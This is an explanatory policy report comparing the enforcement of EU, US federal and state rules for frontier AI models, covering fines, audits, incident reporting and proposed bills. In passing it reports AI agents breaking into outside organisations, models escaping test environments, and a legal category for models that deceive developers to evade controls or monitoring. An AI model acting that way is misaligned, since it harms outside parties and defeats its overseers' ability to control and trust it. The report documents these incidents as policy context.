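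The Commission replies that the Code reduces paperwork, because a company that follows it does not have to invent and defend its own method. The Code is also more flexible than its critics suggest. Signatories can replace many of the listed security measures with others that serve the same purpose, smaller companies can submit less detailed reports, and the Code allows for other methods that are at least as safe and more efficient. Latham & Watkins itself notes that the open questions leave developers some leeway. Companies outside the Code have even more freedom, but only if they can persuade officials that their methods work.

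The chairs warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far less capable than the best. They urged the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest a classification, and make clear that the duties concern only risks specific to the most capable models.

Safety organisations object from the opposite side. In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU must be able to verify claims about training compute and evaluation results. This is the more serious weakness if a company is careless or dishonest, because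 although the Code gives the AI Office a great deal of information, nearly all of it comes from the company whose model is under review.

### What can the Commission do to a developer?

National authorities enforce the act for most AI products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Commission alone enforces the rules on models. This spares developers from dealing with 27 national regulators and avoids delays in national capitals. In March 2026, the official list of national contact points for the act had entries for only eight member states.

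Christoph describes how the Commission can increase the pressure on a developer. It can start by demanding documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if the act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, appointing experts and demanding access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can then require the developer to obey the rules or reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

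The Commission can negotiate with developers. If a developer offers to address a systemic risk, for example by limiting a dangerous function to vetted users, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. EU competition law works similarly. Such agreements could produce changes faster than a long court case, although a vague promise would achieve little even if binding.

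Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than 9 billion euros. Article 101 of the act sets the same maximum for a developer that ignores a request for information or denies access to its model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* also gives this maximum for those offences, but Christoph gives a lower one of 1 per cent or 7.5 million euros.

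According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office sees technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers where discussions are not enough. It had been holding such discussions for a year before August 2026.

The AI Office also now has a secure channel for whistleblowers, which the Code's chairs recommended in July 2025. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the office if they think the model's developer has broken the rules. These companies may notice missing documentation well before an official does.

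### The 2026 amendments and the AI Office's staff

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, did not change the duties of model developers. Wilson Sonsini confirms that it also did not affect the powers over those developers that took effect in August 2026. The package postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

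The AI Office now also supervises AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

The AI Office has a fairly small staff for this work. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament in 2026 that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). At the end of July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission was adding another 38 people to monitor AI companies.

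The Code's chairs had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 to implement the act as a whole. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph. If all 38 new employees joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people, still about 20 short of the chairs' figure. The AI Office's total staff looks closer to the chairs' target of 200, but many of its employees work on other tasks. None of these estimates of staffing needs is based on experience of enforcing the act.

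Hiring people with the right skills may be harder than creating posts for them. The chairs pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which has hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying well above normal government rates and deciding quickly. They also worried that constant deadlines left nobody at the AI Office with time to follow where the technology was heading. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as lead scientific adviser.

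### The first information requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

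Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One, about safety, went to some developers of the most advanced models. The other, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the AI Office's informal discussions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, instead describes a general request, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. In both accounts, only developers of the most advanced models had to answer the safety questions.

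According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission asked developers how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The question about recommendations is particularly useful because a company can pay for an evaluation and then ignore the results.

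The Commission has not named the recipients. Virkkunen said it had not contacted every developer because it had already been in close discussion with some. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, and none had replied before it published. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials left out a well-known company because it had cooperated or because they had not yet got to it.

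The documents were headed "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a model developer that does not respond risks a fine, although for some AI products a company is free not to answer a "simple" request. The requests are a preliminary step and do not mean that the Commission has found a breach (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

In the autumn the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts, however, about whether the act covers models that escape from a test. The open letter of November 2026 urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and withdrawals. Enforcement of the EU's rules for large online platforms suggests that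 this could take time. The Commission opened its first case under them, against X, within months, but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph nevertheless thinks the early cases changed how platforms behaved, because companies that had treated the rules as a formality saw that officials would use their powers.

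## What has the US federal government required, and what has it left voluntary?

The United States has no federal law written for frontier models, and presidents have relied on executive orders instead. In two clear cases, the federal government has imposed requirements on frontier developers. Until January 2025, developers had to report on large training runs. In June 2026, an export directive restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models. Most of the government's other requests, including tests before release, are voluntary. Several bills in Congress would change that, but none had become law by late November 2026.

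### The reporting duty in Biden's order

Leading AI developers made voluntary commitments to Biden's White House in July 2023. Executive Order 14110 made some reports compulsory that October. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. A company had to describe its training plans, who held the model's parameters and how it protected them from theft. It also had to share the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location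 and computing power.

The order required companies to report to the government, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. A developer whose tests showed that its model could help someone make a biological weapon had to report the results and could then release the model. This is why Bengio and colleagues found the order too weak.

The reporting duty ended when Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but never finalised it. A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because the department would have had to follow a formal procedure to repeal it. The government's testing body survived, though the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

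### The Action Plan and the order against state laws

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, consists of recommendations to federal agencies, so it contains neither requirements nor voluntary commitments for companies. It opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". It also recommends that the government lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models and invest in research on understanding and controlling AI systems. CSIS found few concrete details on how the administration would do this.

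The plan advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding, and asked the federal communications regulator to examine whether those rules interfere with its work. Trump turned this approach into instructions on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the money in a broadband programme worth $42.5 billion, a figure reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order.

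This order neither adds nor removes any requirements for developers, so a company in California must still obey California's law until a court or Congress overrides it. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, has nevertheless proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency lacks that power too.

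Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any judge ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. In Utah, the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Federal pressure may therefore have influenced state lawmakers even though its legal basis is untested. The White House's opposition did Fiefia little harm with voters, who chose him over a sitting state senator by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent in a Republican primary that June.

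### Tests before release, and one export directive

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models before release under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed their own, according to CSIS, whose list does not include Meta. A company may refuse to sign, and the Center cannot block a model's release even if it has concerns about the model.

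For a few weeks in 2026, the White House considered restricting the release of some AI models. Anthropic's Mythos had reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said the administration was studying an order under which future models with major security implications would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". That would have put the burden of proof on developers, as Bengio and colleagues had proposed. But the order issued in June only set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their models before release.

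The directive of 12 June was legally binding on Anthropic. The government used export controls to block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for people who are not US citizens. Export law is an awkward tool for AI safety because it governs who may obtain a technology. The directive did not require Anthropic to make either model safer, and an American could misuse them as easily as a foreigner. It does show that the government can act against a particular model within months when officials are worried enough. CSIS concludes that the administration is still firmly deregulatory, but is less resistant to intervening when a model crosses a capability threshold that voluntary arrangements did not anticipate.

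### The White House Accord

The administration's next step was also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the six companies develop frontier models, while Nvidia is best known for the chips used to train them. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the agreement has four steps. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that these include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

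He called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company can decline to sign, and a signatory that dismissed its auditor would not break federal law. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, groups the accord with the government's cybersecurity evaluations as examples of the administration's preference for voluntary safeguards led by industry. The accord goes further than the Center's agreements in one respect, by calling for an audit of the company and not only tests of its models. But federal law does not set a standard for such an audit or give the public a right to see the result.

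### Should federal law override state law?

Congress could replace all of this with binding rules. Much of the debate has been about whether those rules should also override state laws (preemption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revived the idea on 4 June 2026 in a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft combined new federal duties for the largest developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. States would have kept the power to regulate how people use the models.

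Supporters want companies to follow one set of rules instead of fifty. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, warned that a patchwork of state laws would make America fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the group's assumptions.

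The trade group's president, Matt Schruers, made a more practical case at a panel on 1 December. He said states might define AI products differently and that the cost of following many sets of rules falls hardest on small businesses. His example of conflicting duties was online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

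These are good arguments for harmonising the rules on AI products, but much weaker ones for harmonising the rules on frontier safety. The state frontier laws apply to a few very large companies, and CSIS finds that they impose the same core duties, such as publishing a safety framework. They place little burden on small businesses that use someone else's model.

Opponents doubt that Congress will keep up with the technology once it has stopped the states from acting. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, wrote to Congress against the freeze, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They predicted that technology companies would use the freeze in court to attack other state measures. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said state lawmakers had been a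 "backstop for tech accountability" for two decades while Congress stalled. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the plan's federal duties did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Fiefia, who signed the letter, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states deal with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Butler, on the same panel, wanted Congress to match the strongest protections in state law nationally. Courts could then resolve any direct conflicts in the usual way.

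Fiefia and Schruers disagree less than they seem to, since a federal law limited to catastrophic risk could leave most other subjects to the states. The harder question is what happens if the federal standard is too low. States that were free to go further could correct it quickly, but developers would then have to follow several sets of rules again.

### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into separate bills, eleven of which cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees. Obernolte's office presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

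The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. All developers of such models would have to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They would also have to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened.

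A second group of duties depends on the developer's size. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it did. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, so a developer could fail even if it follows its framework. The verifier would report at least every six months and examine models used internally as well as released ones.

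Under the bill, a model is good enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard sets no upper limit on the risk, so a verifier that expected very large benefits could approve a fairly dangerous model. Another weakness is that officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even as algorithms improve.

The strongest provision lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. If a verifier concludes that a model in internal use poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning an immediate danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, it must refer the case to the Secretary within three days. The Secretary can then suspend the model at once, without hearing the company first if the danger is too urgent. This provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company can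 demand a hearing, but it generally cannot go to court until there is a final order. A final order requires written findings of fact and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings. Violations can cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully violate an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government might still be able to issue another directive like the one against Anthropic by giving a different reason, such as keeping a technology away from foreign rivals.

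Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the sponsors are targeting the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect minors, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and enforce general laws, such as privacy laws. Their attorneys general could also sue developers for breaking the federal rules. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for the override.

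The bill could also leave developers with fewer duties in its first year than they have now. Its ban on state rules has no starting date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. The largest would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready.

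Trahan published an outline of a new version on 19 November, but not the full text. It would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes.

Anthropic has privately given members of Congress its own bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The size thresholds in the table come from the policy framework that Anthropic based the bill on.

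| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Reported redraft, November 2026 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger developers | Adds duties on AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement | Very large models, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Checks | Yearly audits for large developers; licensed verifiers for the largest | Adds audits of AI systems that build new models; wider incident reporting | Regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
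| Power to stop a model | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | No change reported | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Effect on state law | Bars new duties in three areas | Overrides only weaker state laws | Overrides some state laws in the same three areas |

The main difference between Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act is who decides to stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would first have to persuade a judge, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This would protect a company from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it could delay action in an emergency. Anthropic has an interest in the question because it was the target of the June directive, but its draft would also require it to accept outside reviews that it can now refuse.

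### After the November 2026 elections

The elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

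Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would prefer the party's own framework to Trahan's bipartisan deal, and her redraft moves in that direction. It will compete with bills that go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency is in place. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Democrats have also not agreed on who should lead the work. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees.

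The Democratic majorities are too small to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a federal law will probably need Trump's signature. In March 2026 his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that overrides state laws. A federal minimum that leaves the strictest state laws in place would give him a national standard but not uniform rules. It may not satisfy the industry either, since companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

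## What do the laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

While Congress debates a national standard, three states have passed binding laws for frontier developers. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, to describe a new model's risks when they release it, and to report serious incidents to the state. None sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be or lets officials stop a release for safety reasons.

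### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter. The 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener would have placed duties on developers, their computing suppliers and even auditors, according to CSIS. One of its most controversial provisions was a "kill switch" for fully shutting down a model, and any copies or lightly modified versions, if its risks passed certain thresholds. CSIS finds that this went well beyond anything negotiators had considered for the EU AI Act.

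The Legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. In his veto message, quoted in the California State Assembly's committee analysis *SB 53*, he agreed that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. But he wanted evidence about where the technology was heading before the state fixed duties in law, and would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous.

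Newsom then asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to supply that evidence. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June (Transparency Coalition, *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). It recommended more transparency from developers and more testing by outside experts.

It also introduced the approach now known as "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices. In return, they must disclose those practices and the evidence behind them, and public bodies get the means to check what they say. The approach is meant to help lawmakers,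 who may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. In July 2025 legislators added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, but removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. They also dropped the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations, which the Legislature doesn't have to follow, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and offered it to other states as a blueprint. It was the first state law specifically about the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law still selects models by training compute,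 although Newsom had objected to choosing them by size.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The three laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, and most of their duties depend on that definition. The risk must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

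The risk must be foreseeable and material. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. A risk also does not count if it comes from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment, breaks into several banks and destroys records that cost $900 million to restore, but nobody is hurt. On the most natural reading of California's law, the developer does not have to report the attack to the state, because the damage is below the $1 billion threshold and so no catastrophic risk has materialised. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer would have to report a serious cyberattack within five days, whatever it cost.

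The developer's safety framework would probably still have to address such an agent, because an agent that can do $900 million of damage could foreseeably do more. The high threshold therefore matters less for planning than for reporting, where it can exempt developers from telling the state about serious events.

### SB 53, duty by duty

Most of the duties in SB 53 apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model above the law's compute threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. GovBuddy's *SB 53* is an online copy of the full statute.

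A large developer must publish a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework", and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and explain why it made the change within 30 days.

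The law lists the subjects a framework must address but sets no standard for how good the developer's answers must be. A developer could meet the requirement on outside evaluators by writing that it seldom uses them. But any promise it makes in the framework is binding. If it promises to test every model for biological dangers and then skips the test to meet a launch date, it has broken the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. The duty to explain changes partly counters that, since a developer that weakens its framework has to do so in public.

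A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers have to report little more than the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include this information in the system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model, so the requirement may add little paperwork.

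Developers can black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. They may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

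- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

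The last kind of incident requires no harm, so it is the only one that could give the state an early warning. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but officials may share them with the Legislature, the governor or the federal government.

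The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. It also may not use contracts to stop them from making such reports. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform directors every quarter.

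An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, as Wilson Sonsini points out. If the employee shows that speaking out contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard strengthens the protection, but the protection covers few people. A salesperson who overhears something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

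Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. For a company that only just counts as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, against up to 3 per cent in the EU, though penalties for several violations could add up. A lawsuit over a broken safety promise might also hurt a developer more, through lost customers and a damaged reputation, than the penalty itself.

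### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a different bill but now repeats much of SB 53 word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after securing an agreement to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a guide by the law firm Wiley. The final version does not require audits or protect whistleblowers, and it sets lower fines than the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

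Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, arguing that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had so far been unwilling to do so (WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026)).

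| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks only from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
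| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
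| State's first yearly summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

All three states keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. A developer whose model is used nationwide will in practice have to meet the shortest deadline, so from January 2027 New York and Illinois could receive a report 12 days before California must. California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, while the other two states' deadlines run from when it knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. A company therefore cannot delay a report in New York or Illinois until its own investigation is finished.

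New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement names the company's contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a large developer.

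The New York office that receives developers' statements may matter more than the statements. Developers pay its running costs, and it can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. New York could therefore tighten some of its rules without a new law, while California's Legislature would have to vote again. Developers in New York must also describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their framework. Those words, which are missing from California's law, could help the office challenge a vague framework.

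Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the most complicated timetable. Registration starts on 1 January 2027. The act takes effect that day, according to LegiScan, and sets no separate start date for incident reporting, which presumably begins then too. Large developers must publish a framework by 1 January 2028, when yearly audits also start. They must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier for researchers to compare companies.

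Illinois also defers more to federal law. If a federal law has equivalent rules on incident reporting and audits, a developer can follow it instead of the whole Illinois act. In California and New York, a developer can substitute federal rules only for the state's incident reporting rules.

Summaries of these laws do not always match the texts. For example, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, presents the anonymous internal channel with monthly updates as going beyond California's law, but California's SB 53 contains the same requirement. Illinois does add one protection by letting employees also take their concerns to the state's emergency management agency.

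### SB 53's first year

The important change under SB 53 in 2026 was that a large developer could be fined for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about it. The number of published frameworks would be a poor measure of the law's success, because the major developers already published them voluntarily. The Legislature acknowledged this in the law itself, but complained that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

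California's law is meant to supply lawmakers with evidence, but that evidence will be slow to arrive. There is no official count of incidents yet. Beginning on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both will give anonymous totals, so the public will not learn from them which company reported what. The Department of Technology's first advice on updating the law's definitions is due on the same date, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

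By November, the governor's office was citing dozens of recent cases in which AI models had escaped from test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). SB 53 did not require developers to report a case unless it involved death or injury, more than $1 billion in damage, or the kind of deception the law describes. The state may therefore have had no right to be told about many of the cases that persuaded the governor to strengthen the law.

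That month Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, seeking to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). A lawsuit over the attacks does not necessarily allege that OpenAI violated SB 53. The act lets Bonta seek penalties when a developer omits a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework, but it does not make the developer liable for damage its model causes. Bonta would need to use another law to recover those losses, and SB 53 leaves other laws in force.

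### Is transparency enough?

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, defends the states' approach. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and he also values it for holding developers to safety commitments. His argument has considerable merit. A law that prescribed a particular test for dangerous biological knowledge might be out of date within a year, whereas SB 53 lets a company adopt a better test as soon as one exists, provided it updates its framework and explains the change.

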